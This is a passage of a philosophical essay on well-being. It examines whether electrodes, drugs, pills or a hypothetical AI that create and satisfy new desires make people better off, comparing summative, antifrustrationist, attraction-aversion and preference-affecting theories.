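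The location of an electrode is also not enough to establish whether it causes liking or wanting. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes findings in rodents that activity within the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring structure can increase liking, decrease it or change wanting, depending on the exact spot. A few case reports suggest that stimulating the nucleus accumbens helps people with anorexia to gain weight, but *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* notes that the stimulation might make food more appealing, increase the motivation to eat, or both. A patient who finds food more enjoyable is in a very different position from one who feels driven to eat, even if they gain the same amount of weight.

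Electrodes may still be able to produce pleasure. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, jefftk (2012) accepts that the early experiments may have stimulated desire, but expects that engineers could learn to tell desire from pleasure and aim for pleasure, or for both. They would need a way to check which they had produced, and counting button presses would not be enough.

### Two senses of desire

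Suppose an electrode gives a patient a strong urge to press its button but very little enjoyment. He presses it 1,000 times, and each press delivers the current he wanted. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a feeling would say he has gained almost nothing. A preference theorist who counts whatever people are moved to pursue would have to say that 1,000 of his preferences have been satisfied. They would also disagree about taking the device away. The hedonist would say the patient would lose little, while the preference theorist would say it would frustrate his strongest desire.

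A preference-hedonist would count the patient's present sensation as pleasant if he wants it to continue, but not if his urge is only ever to press the button again.

Preference theorists can avoid the awkward verdict by counting only some desires. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that the word "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anything they do voluntarily is something they wanted to do. In the other sense, a person wants something only if they are genuinely attracted to it and feel some enthusiasm for it. He illustrates the difference with Justin Gosling's story of a man who longs to go for a country walk but freely chooses to spend the afternoon with a depressed acquaintance. The man most wanted to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk appealed to him.

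Heathwood thinks that only the satisfaction of genuine attraction makes a life go better. His clearest example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music or news, and he takes no interest in the radios. A theory that counts behavioural desires implies that he benefits each time he turns one on, but Heathwood's theory implies that he never does. If B-19 likewise felt no genuine attraction when he pressed his button 1,500 times, Heathwood's theory implies that the presses did him no good.

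One objection is that this excludes too much. A being might have goals and pursue them without ever being attracted to anything. If it set out to win a game of chess and won, things might seem to have gone well for it. Heathwood replies that people who think so are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. In his view, a being that would not mind losing at all gets nothing out of winning, and he compares such a being to the chess computer Deep Blue.

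Heathwood's two senses don match Berridge's two processes, because Berridge's wanting can be a fierce craving, and Heathwood counts cravings as genuine attraction. He describes a smoker who resists cigarettes for a month because he knows they cause cancer. The man wants to smoke "with gusto", while not smoking has no appeal, so Heathwood concludes that the month went badly for him even though he did what he had resolved to do. The woman with the thalamic electrode may have been like the smoker. If she was strongly attracted to the stimulation, Heathwood's theory counts it as a benefit to her while it lasted, to be weighed against the family life and health she was losing. Her pleas to have the device kept away would count against the stimulation only to the extent that she was truly averse to using the device, rather than merely convinced that she should stop.

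Heathwood also believes that someone who is attracted to a thing while believing they have it thereby takes pleasure in it. If that is right, his theory and hedonism will usually give the same verdict on a patient's experience while the current is on. The verdicts could still differ if a patient vividly wants the current beforehand but stops wanting it the moment it arrives, as might happen if an electrode produced wanting without pleasure. A hedonist would see no benefit in satisfying such an urge. Heathwood would have to specify whether a desire still counts if it is gone by the time its object arrives. There is a further question, which arises for all addictions, of whether it benefits anyone to satisfy a want that the electrode itself created.

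### When an algorithm sets the dose

Doctors who treat depression with electrodes disagree about whether they should be producing pleasure. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, whose first patient had the operation in 2003, told Frank that making people happy is not her job. She aims to bring them "from minus 10 to 0" by quietening a region that is overactive in depression. She predicts that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients demanding more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, thinks the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression. He stimulates a pathway in the reward system and says he has never seen it make a patient manic.

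In both approaches the clinician chooses a setting, and the patient can come back and ask for a different one. In closed-loop stimulation, the implant monitors the brain and an algorithm decides when to deliver current. Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported an early success in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021). Their patient was a 36-year-old woman whom other treatments had not helped. The team first recorded from electrodes in several brain regions while she rated her symptoms. They found a pattern of fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that appeared when she felt worst, and a site near the nucleus accumbens where stimulation relieved her symptoms. They then implanted a device that detected the pattern and responded with six seconds of current, up to a daily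 limit. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within twelve days and, some months later, to below 10, which counts as remission. Because the study had one patient and no comparison group, it showed that the method could work but not how often it would.

Scangos's patient did not have to press a button or ask for stimulation. This avoids the problem of interpreting a patient's demands, but makes the choice of signal that triggers stimulation much more important. Scangos's team chose a signal that tracked the distress she reported, so the device was idle when she felt well. If a designer instead chose a signal that tracked wanting, the implant could keep a patient wanting more stimulation without making her any happier, and her asking to keep it would not reveal the mistake.

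## An addictive drug, a painted tree and the value of satisfying created preferences

If an electrode makes a patient crave its current, a preference theorist has to decide whether satisfying the craving does the patient any good. Real patients make poor test cases, because nobody can be sure how much they also enjoyed the current. Parfit's imagined drug avoids this problem because it gives no enjoyment.

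### A desire every morning

Suppose Parfit injects you with an addictive drug to make your life go better. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire would become very painful if you went an hour without satisfying it, but Parfit gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The rest of your day goes on as before.

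You would probably have refused the drug, and you would probably always regret becoming addicted, because you dislike the thought of being addicted to anything and carrying supplies everywhere is a nuisance. But your wish to avoid these things may be far weaker than your desire for the drug when you wake up.

A summative theory adds up all satisfied preferences and subtracts all frustrated ones, weighted by strength. Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the morning desire has strength 10 and your wish not to be addicted has strength 2 each day. Over a year, satisfying the morning desire adds 365 × 10 = 3,650 points and frustrating the wish subtracts 365 × 2 = 730, for a total of +2,920. Without the drug, that wish would have been satisfied, for a total of +730. The theory implies that the drug made you 2,190 points better off, and that a more addictive drug would have been better still. Parfit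 finds this implausible and thinks people can reject it without being hedonists.

Giving more weight to frustration doesn't solve the problem. The paper *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* describes a "pessimist" who thinks that frustrating a desire is five times as bad as satisfying it is good. For the pessimist, the drug year scores 3,650 − 3,650 = 0, which is worse than the year without the drug. But if the morning desire had a strength of 20, the drug year would score +3,650 and would again be better than the year without it.

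We could instead measure the share of a person's desires that are satisfied, weighted by strength, rather than the total. Hemmerich (2023) discusses this view, called proportionalism, in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*. On this view, whether the drug benefits you depends on how well your life was going. Suppose your ordinary desires have a combined strength of 20 a day. If you satisfy 12, the drug raises your overall share from 64% to 69%. If you satisfy 18, it lowers your share from 91% to 88%. So a proportionalist would have to recommend the addiction to people whose lives are going badly, even though it improves nothing they cared about.

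### Why Parfit does not ignore unwanted desires

Parfit considers the answer that the morning desires don't count because you would rather not have them, but he rejects it because of what it implies about pain.

He thinks a sensation is painful because the person having it wants it to stop. As evidence, he mentions drugs after which people report that their sensations feel the same but no longer bother them. Doctors would regard such drugs as effective painkillers. Someone in agony has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have that desire, because if she stopped disliking her state it would no longer be painful. If unwanted desires don't count, then her desire for the agony to stop doesn't count, and the theory implies that great pain cannot be bad for her.

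This argument depends on Parfit's account of pain. Someone who thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels could ignore all unwanted desires and still condemn agony, but would no longer hold that welfare consists only in getting what one wants. Parfit accepts that some other revision might work, but thinks it is simpler to change which preferences count.

### Preferences about a whole life

A global preference is about one's whole life, or a large part of it considered as a whole. Parfit proposes counting only global preferences. You would prefer a life without the addiction, both before the injection and after it, so on his view the drug makes your life worse. The 365 morning desires don't count because you already took them into account when you formed your preference about the life that contains them.

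Parfit also uses global preferences to deal with another result of adding things up. Suppose you can have either fifty superb years, full of love and achievement, or a vastly longer life in which each day is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures. If a superb day is worth 1,000 points and a barely good one 1, the long life overtakes the superb one after 50,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe the long life would be better, and he expects most people would prefer the fifty years whichever life they led.

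The words "whichever life they led" matter because the addict in Parfit's drug case goes on regretting the addiction, so her global preference is the same with the drug as without it. That would change if a chemist added an ingredient that makes addicts glad to be addicts. Say that before the injection you prefer, with a strength of 2, to live without the drug, and afterwards you prefer, with a strength of 8, to live with it. The rule that Parfit used for his evening with *King Lear* favours the stronger preference, so it favours life with the modified drug by 8 to 2, and the chemist could have made the margin as large as he liked.

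A global theorist could respond by counting only the preferences you had before the injection. This gives the answer most people want about the drug, but it would also tie people to preferences they had outgrown, which is a serious problem when a treatment replaces much of what someone cares about. Hemmerich also points out that restricting a theory to global preferences determines which preferences count but not how to add them up, so a global theorist still has to say whether a new global preference that comes with its own satisfaction makes a life better.

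### A purple tree in Sydney

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige asked this question about all kinds of preferences. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he assumes for the sake of argument that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He then compares having a satisfied preference with not having the preference at all. On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, the two are equally good when everything else is equal, and only frustrated preferences make things worse.

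In a 2023 example from Fehige and Ulla Wessels, somebody paints a tree near the Sydney Opera House purple, and a woman takes a pill that makes her want that tree to be purple. To rule out side effects, we can assume that she lives in Oslo, will never see the tree, and takes no pleasure in thinking about it. She now has one more satisfied preference than before. Few people would say that her life has improved, or that anyone should manufacture the pills.

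Fehige and Wessels call the opposing view orexigenicism, from the Greek word for appetite. It holds that creating a preference and satisfying it makes things better. The argument for it is that if satisfied preferences are what make a life go well, then a life with more of them contains more of what is good, wherever the preferences came from. For example, parents who teach a child to love music and then take her to concerts appear to have enriched her life by giving her a want and satisfying it.

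An antifrustrationist can reply that other things are not equal in the child's case. She enjoys the concerts, and they also satisfy wants she already had, such as wanting company and not wanting to be bored. The tree is a better test because it involves neither enjoyment nor existing wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." He believes that people have a duty to satisfy those who have preferences, but no duty to create others whose preferences would be satisfied.

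This resembles a remark by the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* echoes the remark in its title and describes an earlier exchange between John Rawls and Brian Barry. Rawls objected that anyone who values the satisfaction of desire must be willing to swap their desires for ones that are easier to satisfy. Barry answered that this would follow only if satisfaction were valuable wherever it occurred. He thought it more plausible that the good consists in satisfying the wants a person actually has.

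One argument against this kind of neutrality divides the two acts between two people. Suppose one person gives the woman her pill, and another, who knows nothing about it, hears that she would like the tree to be purple and paints it for her. The painter seems to have done her some good, as people generally do when they grant each other's wishes. If giving her the pill was neither good nor bad, the two acts together must have done her good. It can hardly matter that two people performed them, so one person who does both should benefit her as well.

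Antifrustrationists answer that taking the pill made her worse off. Hemmerich reports that Peter Singer once tentatively defended the view by comparing it to a ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debt and satisfying it cancels the debt. If the wish has a strength of 10, the pill lowers her welfare by 10 points and painting the tree restores them. The painter did help her, but only by returning her to the level of welfare she had before the pill.

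Let *d* be the strength of a desire, and let *s* be 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it is frustrated. On a summative theory, each desire contributes *d*(2*s* − 1) to welfare, which is +*d* or −*d*. On an antifrustrationist theory, it contributes −*d*(1 − *s*), which is 0 or −*d*. On the antifrustrationist theory, the morning injections in Parfit's case therefore add nothing, while the frustrated wish not to be addicted still subtracts 730. The year's total is −730, compared with 0 for a year without the drug.

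The result for the improved drug is less comforting, because an antifrustrationist can deny that this drug benefited you but cannot find anything wrong with the year that followed. If the new ingredient erases the wish not to be addicted and leaves only satisfied desires, that year scores 0.

### Desires that come true as soon as they form

A summative theorist could dismiss the tree example without becoming an antifrustrationist. Parfit's preferred theories count only preferences about one's own life, and the colour of a tree in Sydney has nothing to do with the life of a woman in Oslo.

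Hemmerich's examples are harder to dismiss. He calls a desire *trivially satisfied* if it is already satisfied when the person forms it. In one example, Gertrude turns 80 and forms a desire to live past 70. The desire is neither strange nor confused, since many people think a good life has a certain length and want to reach such an age for its own sake. It is also plainly about her own life. Hemmerich asks us to imagine that she feels no gladness or gratitude about it. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. If each desire has a strength of 3, a summative theory implies that she has gained 12 points, although the only change is that she now wants four things she already had.

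Hemmerich considers several ways to avoid this result:

- Some theorists count only the desires people would keep if they were rational and fully informed. Gertrude could easily keep hers.
- Counting only global preferences doesn't help, because a desire to reach a certain age is about one's whole life.
- A theorist could simply exclude trivially satisfied desires. But suppose Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50. If she forms it one second before her fiftieth birthday, it counts, and if she forms it on the stroke of midnight, it doesn't.
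- Excluding desires that will almost certainly come true without anyone trying would remove this oddity but produce another. Eve longs to see her friend Florence. If they arrange to have coffee, meeting Florence is good for Eve. If they happen to be in the same train carriage and are bound to run into each other when they get off, it isn't.

Heathwood's theory, on which only genuine attraction matters, is another possible solution. Heathwood used it to explain why a person gains nothing from a new desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which nobody finds exciting. Hemmerich responds with an example from his school days, when a friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation linking *e* and π, and he wanted it to be true because it was beautiful. It was already true, and he says he still wants it to be true now that he has seen the proof. His attraction is real, but it is hard to believe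 that his life improved the moment he formed the desire, apart from any pleasure he took in it.

These examples don't fully answer a theorist who counts only genuine attractions to things in one's own life. Hemmerich is genuinely attracted to Euler's identity, but it isn't about his own life. Gertrude's desire is about her own life, but Hemmerich has removed the feelings that would show she was attracted to what she desires. If she were delighted to have lived past 70, it would no longer seem absurd that she was better off. Such a theory might therefore survive his objection, if its defenders could say what counts as part of one's own life. It would still have trouble with Parfit's drug, since the morning desire is about the addict's own life and could be a fierce craving.

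Antifrustrationism avoids the problem, because a trivially satisfied desire contributes nothing. Hemmerich allows that someone could take his argument as an indirect reason to accept antifrustrationism, but he does not, because he thinks it has worse problems. He offers no other solution and concludes that preference theories face a serious challenge whether or not they treat new satisfied desires as a gain.

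### Bliss for someone who lacks nothing

Preference-hedonists define pleasure in terms of wanting, so on their view, giving someone a new pleasure means giving them a new preference and satisfying it. Antifrustrationism therefore applies to bliss as well as to painted trees.

Suppose a contented man has everything he wants. An AI puts him into a state of bliss, and while it lasts he has a desire of strength 10 for it to continue, which is satisfied. His score stays at 0. A second man has longed for relief from misery every day for years, also with a strength of 10, which lowers his score by 3,650 points a year. The same bliss brings him up to 0. An antifrustrationist thinks the treatment did the second man a great deal of good and the first man none, even if their experiences during it were identical.

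*Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this reasoning to people who think only experiences matter. Its premise is that an interest gives people a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it. It uses this premise to defend tranquilism, the view that a state of mind is as good as it could be when it contains no craving for anything to be different. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is just a sensation can reject the premise and count the contented man's bliss as a gain.

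Common sense also supports such a hedonist, at least in small cases. If the contented man walks past an open window and hears someone playing the cello beautifully, it seems to do him good, though he wasn't longing for it. An antifrustrationist can reply that he was not quite as contented as he looked, since most people have a general wish for some beauty and enjoyment in life. That is plausible, but it makes antifrustrationism a weaker objection to the AI, because if nearly everyone wants more enjoyment than they have, nearly everyone would gain something from the treatment.

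The view does imply a limit on the gain. Suppose that before the woman in the opening scene heard of any treatment, she wished for more joy with a strength of 4. Fully satisfying that wish is worth 4 × 365 = 1,460 points a year. If the AI made her bliss ten times as intense and made her want it ten times as much, she would gain nothing more. On a summative theory, by contrast, every increase in the new desire increases the benefit.

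An antifrustrationist should also advise a person who was already content to decline the treatment if there is even a slight chance that the system will fail. The treatment cannot raise his score above 0, and once he has come to want the bliss, any interruption would frustrate a strong desire. Merely describing the treatment to him could do harm, if it made him want something he then could not have.

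### Removing desires, and lives that are almost perfect

If frustration is the only thing that makes a life worse, then getting rid of a desire is exactly as good as satisfying it. Hemmerich illustrates the consequence with Beth, a prisoner who strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed. Another inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom permanently. Hemmerich stipulates that, apart from that desire, she would be about as frustrated outside as in prison.

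Suppose Beth's desire has a strength of 100 and the tunnel works 95% of the time. The tunnel leaves an expected frustration of 5 points and the pill leaves none, so an antifrustrationist who cares only about Beth's welfare should give her the pill. On a summative theory, the tunnel has an expected value of 95 − 5 = 90 points and the pill 0, so she should escape.

Antifrustrationism is only a partial defence against an AI that makes people easy to satisfy. It denies that giving people new, easily satisfied wants benefits them. But an AI could also take away the wants they find hard to fulfil, and an antifrustrationist has to count that as a gain as large as fulfilling those wants.

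Hemmerich's other example is Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Antifrustrationism implies that she is as well off as anyone could be. Hemmerich stipulates that she no longer has any aversions, unlike real people with depression, who usually suffer and want not to, which would lower their welfare on this theory. Even so, it seems wrong to say that Anna's life could not be going better. He thinks this problem will arise for any theory on which satisfying new desires adds nothing to welfare, since the obvious way for Anna's life to improve is for her to form new interests and pursue them.

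The most notorious implication of antifrustrationism is that a life with even one frustrated desire is worse than never having existed, however many other desires are satisfied. Imagine a woman who lives for 80 years and satisfies desires with a combined strength of 100 every day, but never sees the northern lights, which she wanted with a strength of 1. Her life scores nearly three million points on a summative theory but −1 on antifrustrationism, which is lower than the 0 of never having existed.

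Singer suggested avoiding this by setting the zero point lower, so that a life counts as worth living unless it contains more than a certain amount of frustration. If this allowance were 1,000 points, the woman's life would score +999. But Hemmerich notes that Singer conceded the allowance looks ad hoc. If satisfied desires add nothing to a life, it is hard to say where the extra 1,000 points come from.

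The Center on Long-Term Risk counts Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg and Nils Holtug among the view's most interesting critics. All three discussed it in works on the value of creating people, and the organisation treated how to answer them as an open question. According to Hemmerich, Fehige responds to the northern lights example by accepting that a life with even one frustrated preference is not worth living.

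That may be easier to accept about starting a life than about continuing one. Once the woman exists, she wants to go on living, finish her work and see her children grow up, and death would frustrate all of these desires. An antifrustrationist can therefore think that it would have been slightly better if she had never been born, but that it would be much worse if she died tomorrow.

But this reply works only if desires still count after the person who had them has died. Otherwise a sudden, painless death would end all her frustrations without harming her. Parfit argues that they do count. He imagines that he tries hard to be a good parent and then goes into exile, where he can never learn that his mistakes have ruined his children's lives. A theory that counts all of his preferences about his own life implies that this is bad for him, even though he doesn't know about it. If his ignorance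 makes no difference, Parfit argues, then neither should his death, since it only ensures that he will never find out.

An antifrustrationist who accepts this argument can also give a better account of Beth's case. If a desire can count after its owner has died, it can presumably count after a pill has removed it, so Beth's wish to be free remains frustrated as long as she is in prison. But the theory must then say which former desires still count, and for how long. Beth's wish for freedom seems to matter the day after she swallows the pill, but hardly anyone is worse off today because a wish they had at age six to become an astronaut went unfulfilled.

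### Attractions and aversions

*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* takes a position between the two views. It argues that what people call a desire is usually a mixture of two attitudes, attraction and aversion. The author strongly desires not to be covered in ants. If an ant researcher spilled a bucket of them on him, he would be much worse off than someone who didn't mind ants. But on a morning when he walks to work without meeting any ants, he is no better off than that person, because he has a strong aversion to being covered in ants and hardly any attraction to being free of them.

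In other cases the reverse is true, as when somebody would love to get a new computer for Christmas. The paper concludes that satisfying an attraction is good for a person but frustrating it is not bad, whereas frustrating an aversion is bad but satisfying it is not good. On this view, summative theorists are right about attractions and antifrustrationists are right about aversions.

What the theories imply about Parfit's drug depends heavily on the mixture of attraction and aversion in the addict's desire. Parfit says only that she has a strong desire for the injection, which could mean that she loves the prospect of having it or that she can't bear to go without it. The table applies each theory to the figures used above, and treats the wish not to be addicted as an aversion where the distinction matters.

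| Theory | Year with the drug | Year without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summative, counting all preferences | +2,920 | +730 |
| Summative, counting only global preferences | −730 | +730 |
| Antifrustrationism | −730 | 0 |
| Attraction and aversion, if she loves the injection | +2,920 | 0 |
| Attraction and aversion, if she can't bear to miss it | −730 | 0 |

The middle view avoids the worst implications of antifrustrationism. On this view, the woman who never saw the northern lights has an excellent life, because she got most of what she was attracted to. The view also implies that Beth should use the tunnel. If her desire consists of an attraction to freedom of strength 40 and an aversion to prison of strength 60, the pill brings her to 0, but the tunnel has an expected value of 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = +35. Many trivially satisfied desires also add nothing to welfare on this view, so nobody becomes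 better off by acquiring a dread of dinosaurs.

The distinction between attraction and aversion gives much less protection against created pleasures. If the woman in the opening scene loves her daily treatment, she has a strong attraction and satisfies it every day, which counts as a gain even if she didn't want the treatment before the AI came along. The same would be true of the woman in Oslo if her pill made her love the idea of a purple tree. Those who find that absurd need another reason to discount attractions that a pill has produced.

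## A pill that replaces what a person cares about

An attraction created by a pill looks more suspect when it replaces something the person already loved. Fehige's woman in Oslo keeps everything she had and gains a wish about a tree, but the philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagined a pill that takes away much of what a person cares about.

Arneson is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows the pill would raise his lifetime satisfaction.

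Most readers look down on that second life, which muddles the case, so a later version replaces it with a life of reading. After taking this pill, Arneson wants only to know more about the world. He leaves Sam, his friends and his career, lives modestly on savings or a little work, and happily reads science all day. He would have been very happy without the pill, but with it he does better on every subjective measure, including pleasure, satisfied preferences and contentment with his life as a whole. Unlike the man in Nozick's tank, he has no false beliefs about what he is doing. To set aside harm to other people, we can suppose that Sam and the others take similar pills and don't miss him.

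Afterwards Arneson approves of the change and would refuse a second pill that reversed it. But the first pill produced that approval, and a chemist could just as easily produce disapproval. If somebody slipped him the second pill, he would care about Sam and his bicycle again and, remembering both lives, could judge that the first pill had been a mistake.

Rawls had swaps like this in mind when he objected in 1982 that theories on which satisfaction is valuable wherever it occurs treat people as "bare persons", who are ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. A bare person would replace anything, and would leave even Sam for a sufficiently satisfying hobby, so it is fair to ask whether such a person loves Sam at all.

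Some people may not mind being bare persons. If Arneson cares more about his own satisfaction than about Sam, philosophy and mountain biking combined, the pill gives him what he already wants most, and it is hard to object on his behalf. The case is difficult if he understands exactly what the pill would do and doesn't want it at all.

### Preferences that exist now, or whatever we choose

Preference-affecting views are modeled on person-affecting views, which all share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people but differ over whose happiness matters. Each person-affecting view has a counterpart for preferences.

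- **Presentism.** Presentists about people care only about those who exist now. Presentists about preferences count only the preferences that exist at the time of the choice.
- **Necessitarianism.** Necessitarians about people care about everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people who are not yet born. Necessitarians about preferences count the preferences that will exist whatever we choose.
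- **Actualism.** Actualists about people judge each outcome by the interests of the people who exist in it. Actualists about preferences judge each outcome by the preferences that exist in it.

A student of 20 may have no interest in pensions, but she will want a decent income at 70 whichever career she picks. A presentist ignores that future preference, while a necessitarian counts it.

Under actualism, a preference can count against the choice or event that created it. Suppose that Bobby's parents die, and Alice adopts him and comes to love him. She would never have met him if they had lived, but he would have been better off with them. Because she loves him, she wishes they had survived. An actualist concludes that, as far as her love for Bobby is concerned, it would have been better if his parents had lived and she had never come to love him.

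### Sixty against two hundred

Suppose Arneson's old attachments have a combined strength of 60 and his new ones would have a combined strength of 200. On a total view, such as a summative theory, every preference counts, whenever it arises. If he refuses the pill, he satisfies his old attachments and scores +60. If he takes it, he satisfies the new ones and frustrates the old ones, for a total of 200 − 60 = +140, so on this view he should take the pill.

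Arneson has only his old attachments when he chooses, so a presentist scores refusing the pill at +60 and taking it at −60. These scores would be the same if the new attachments were ten times as strong.

The actualist verdict depends on the rule actualists use to get from judgements of each outcome to what is permitted. The simplest rule, *weak actualism*, permits an option if it is best according to all the preferences that would exist if the person chose it. If Arneson refuses, he has only his old attachments, which put refusing at +60 and the pill at −60, so he was permitted to refuse. If he takes the pill, then even if we still count his old attachments, his preferences put the pill at 200 − 60 = +140 and refusing at 60 − 200 = −140, so he was also permitted to take it.

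Weak actualism would forbid the pill only if the new attachments were weaker than the old ones. If the new attachments had a strength of 50, the preferences in the pill outcome would put the pill at 50 − 60 = −10 and refusing at +10. So the rule forbids a pill that creates weaker attachments and permits one that creates stronger ones, which is the reverse of what someone worried about manipulation would want.

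This result limits the case preference-affecting views can make against such pills. On all three versions, Arneson is not required to take the pill for the sake of the new satisfactions, but a weak actualist has no objection if he does, or if a friend lets him swallow it by accident.

### Whether a vanished preference still counts

The pill erases Arneson's love for Sam, so a necessitarian's verdict depends on whether an erased preference still counts. If it does, his old attachments count whether or not he takes the pill, and the necessitarian agrees with the presentist that he should refuse it.

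Many preference theorists think that a preference counts only while somebody has it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change …*, describes a "concurrentist" theory, on which what is good for people is getting what they want while they still want it. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) defends concurrentism and adds that people must be aware that they have got what they want. Next year, Arneson will love Sam only if he refuses the pill, and will love reading only if he takes it. If these theorists are right, a necessitarian, who counts only preferences that will exist whichever option he chooses, can count neither.

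Antifrustrationists, who think only frustrated preferences affect the score, must also decide whether attachments still count once they are gone. On their view, refusing the pill scores 0 because he satisfies his attachments. Taking it scores −60 if his abandoned attachments remain frustrated, and 0 if they stop counting.

| View | If vanished preferences still count | If they stop counting |
|---|---|---|
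| Total | Take the pill (+140 against +60) | Take the pill (+200 against +60) |
| Presentist | Refuse (+60 against −60) | Refuse (+60 against −60) |
| Necessitarian | Refuse (+60 against −60) | Tie at 0 |
| Antifrustrationist | Refuse (0 against −60) | Tie at 0 |
| Weak actualist | Either is permissible | Either is permissible |

The presentist's answer is the same in both columns because a presentist judges the whole future by today's preferences, whatever happens to them later.

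The answer can differ from one preference to another. Parfit pointed out that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if they still feel like it then. If they have lost interest by moonrise, they lose nothing by staying on the beach.

Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019) discusses a similar example from the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It seems wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire, or that going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that desires can also be *cancelled*. On their account, every desire has an object and a condition, and if the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. The condition on Tom's desire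 is that he still wants to eat.

Shaw thinks this third category is unnecessary because the word "satisfied" has several senses. In one sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens. In another, it is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as hunger ends with a meal. Tom ate, but his desire had already gone, so the meal could not end it. A pill that erased his hunger would end the desire without satisfying it in either sense. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) also defends the standard view, that a desire is satisfied if and only if its object comes about, against the problem of self-conditional desires.

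Whichever analysis is right, some of Arneson's desires are probably conditional on his continuing to have them, and others aren't. He may want to go biking on Sunday only if he still feels like it then, so the pill would cancel that desire. Even a presentist could accept this, because wanting to bike on that condition doesn't involve wanting to keep wanting it. But his desire to stay with Sam isn't conditional on his continuing to have it. Someone whose love was conditional in this way would be close to Rawls's bare person.

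The distinction also helps with cases in which losing a desire seems to be a benefit. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes a man who strongly wants to be taller and can't do anything about it. It would plausibly be good for him to come to want to be exactly the height he is. Suppose the old wish has a strength of 10. If it still counts as frustrated after he loses it, his welfare stays at −10, and on a preference-affecting view his new wish adds nothing. If it stops counting when he loses it, his welfare rises from −10 to 0. So anyone who wants to condemn Arneson's pill but welcome this man's new desire has to say that love for a spouse can still count after it has gone, but a wish to be taller can't. That is believable, since the man might well be relieved to stop minding his height, whereas Arneson dreads no longer caring about Sam.

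### Regretting whatever you choose

Weak actualism permits both of Arneson's options because you would prefer whichever one you chose. The philosopher Krister Bykvist found a case where it forbids both options. Suppose you are thinking of getting married. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that yours falls short, and prefer to be single. If you stay single, you will have lower standards and prefer to be married. Weak actualism forbids both because, whichever you chose, you would prefer the other.

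*Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) uses the same case to argue that preference theorists face a worse problem, which is that two attractive ideas threaten to contradict each other. One is that a person's good depends on what they desire, and the other is that people have to prefer whichever option is better for them. The marriage case suggests why, because whether marrying or staying single is better for you, you will prefer the worse option if you choose the better one.

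One solution is to choose the option you would regret less. Suppose that if you marry, your wish to be single will have a strength of 7, and if you stay single, your wish to be married will have a strength of 3. Under this rule, you should stay single. The same rule works when you must create one of two people, either of whom would be miserable. Whichever person you create would rather not have been created, but the more miserable one would have the stronger complaint, so it is better to create the other.

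The tie-break is sensible for marriage but doesn't help with the pill, because Arneson would not on balance regret either choice. If we instead compared how strongly he would endorse each choice, the pill would win by 140 to 60, but we would be using the total view again.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, also concludes that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. In the marriage case, this excludes the longing you would feel for married life as a single person. For Arneson, it seems to exclude the horror he would still feel at the life of reading if he refused the pill. That horror was one of the more natural reasons for thinking the pill would be bad for him, so a preference-affecting theorist who wants to argue against taking it has to reject Bykvist's conclusion or find another reason.

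### A verdict that changes overnight

Presentism gives a clear answer before Arneson takes the pill, but the answer changes as soon as he has taken it. If a friend then offers him the second pill, which would restore his love for Sam, his present attachments are the new ones, so a presentist scores leaving him as he is at +200 and changing him back at −200. A presentist who tried to keep the first pill from him therefore has to keep the second from him too.

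Necessitarians change their advice too, because the new attachments now exist whatever he does next. They can still count his love for Sam, if vanished preferences count, but it is worth only 60 points against 200.

Presentists also have trouble with predictable changes in what a person wants. Suppose that this evening a hypnotist will make a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. You can't prevent this, but you can order the book for her, and it will arrive too late unless you order it today. Ordering it seems kind. But she doesn't want it yet, so a presentist has to say that ordering it would do her no good. A necessitarian gives the more sensible answer, because she will want the book whatever you do.

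We also get the wrong answer in some cases if we try to avoid both problems by going by the preferences people will have if nobody interferes. If Arneson mistakes the pill for a sweet and is about to eat it, he will have the preferences of a contented reader of science unless someone interferes. Under this rule, a friend should therefore not warn him.

### Teaching, recovery and changing one's mind

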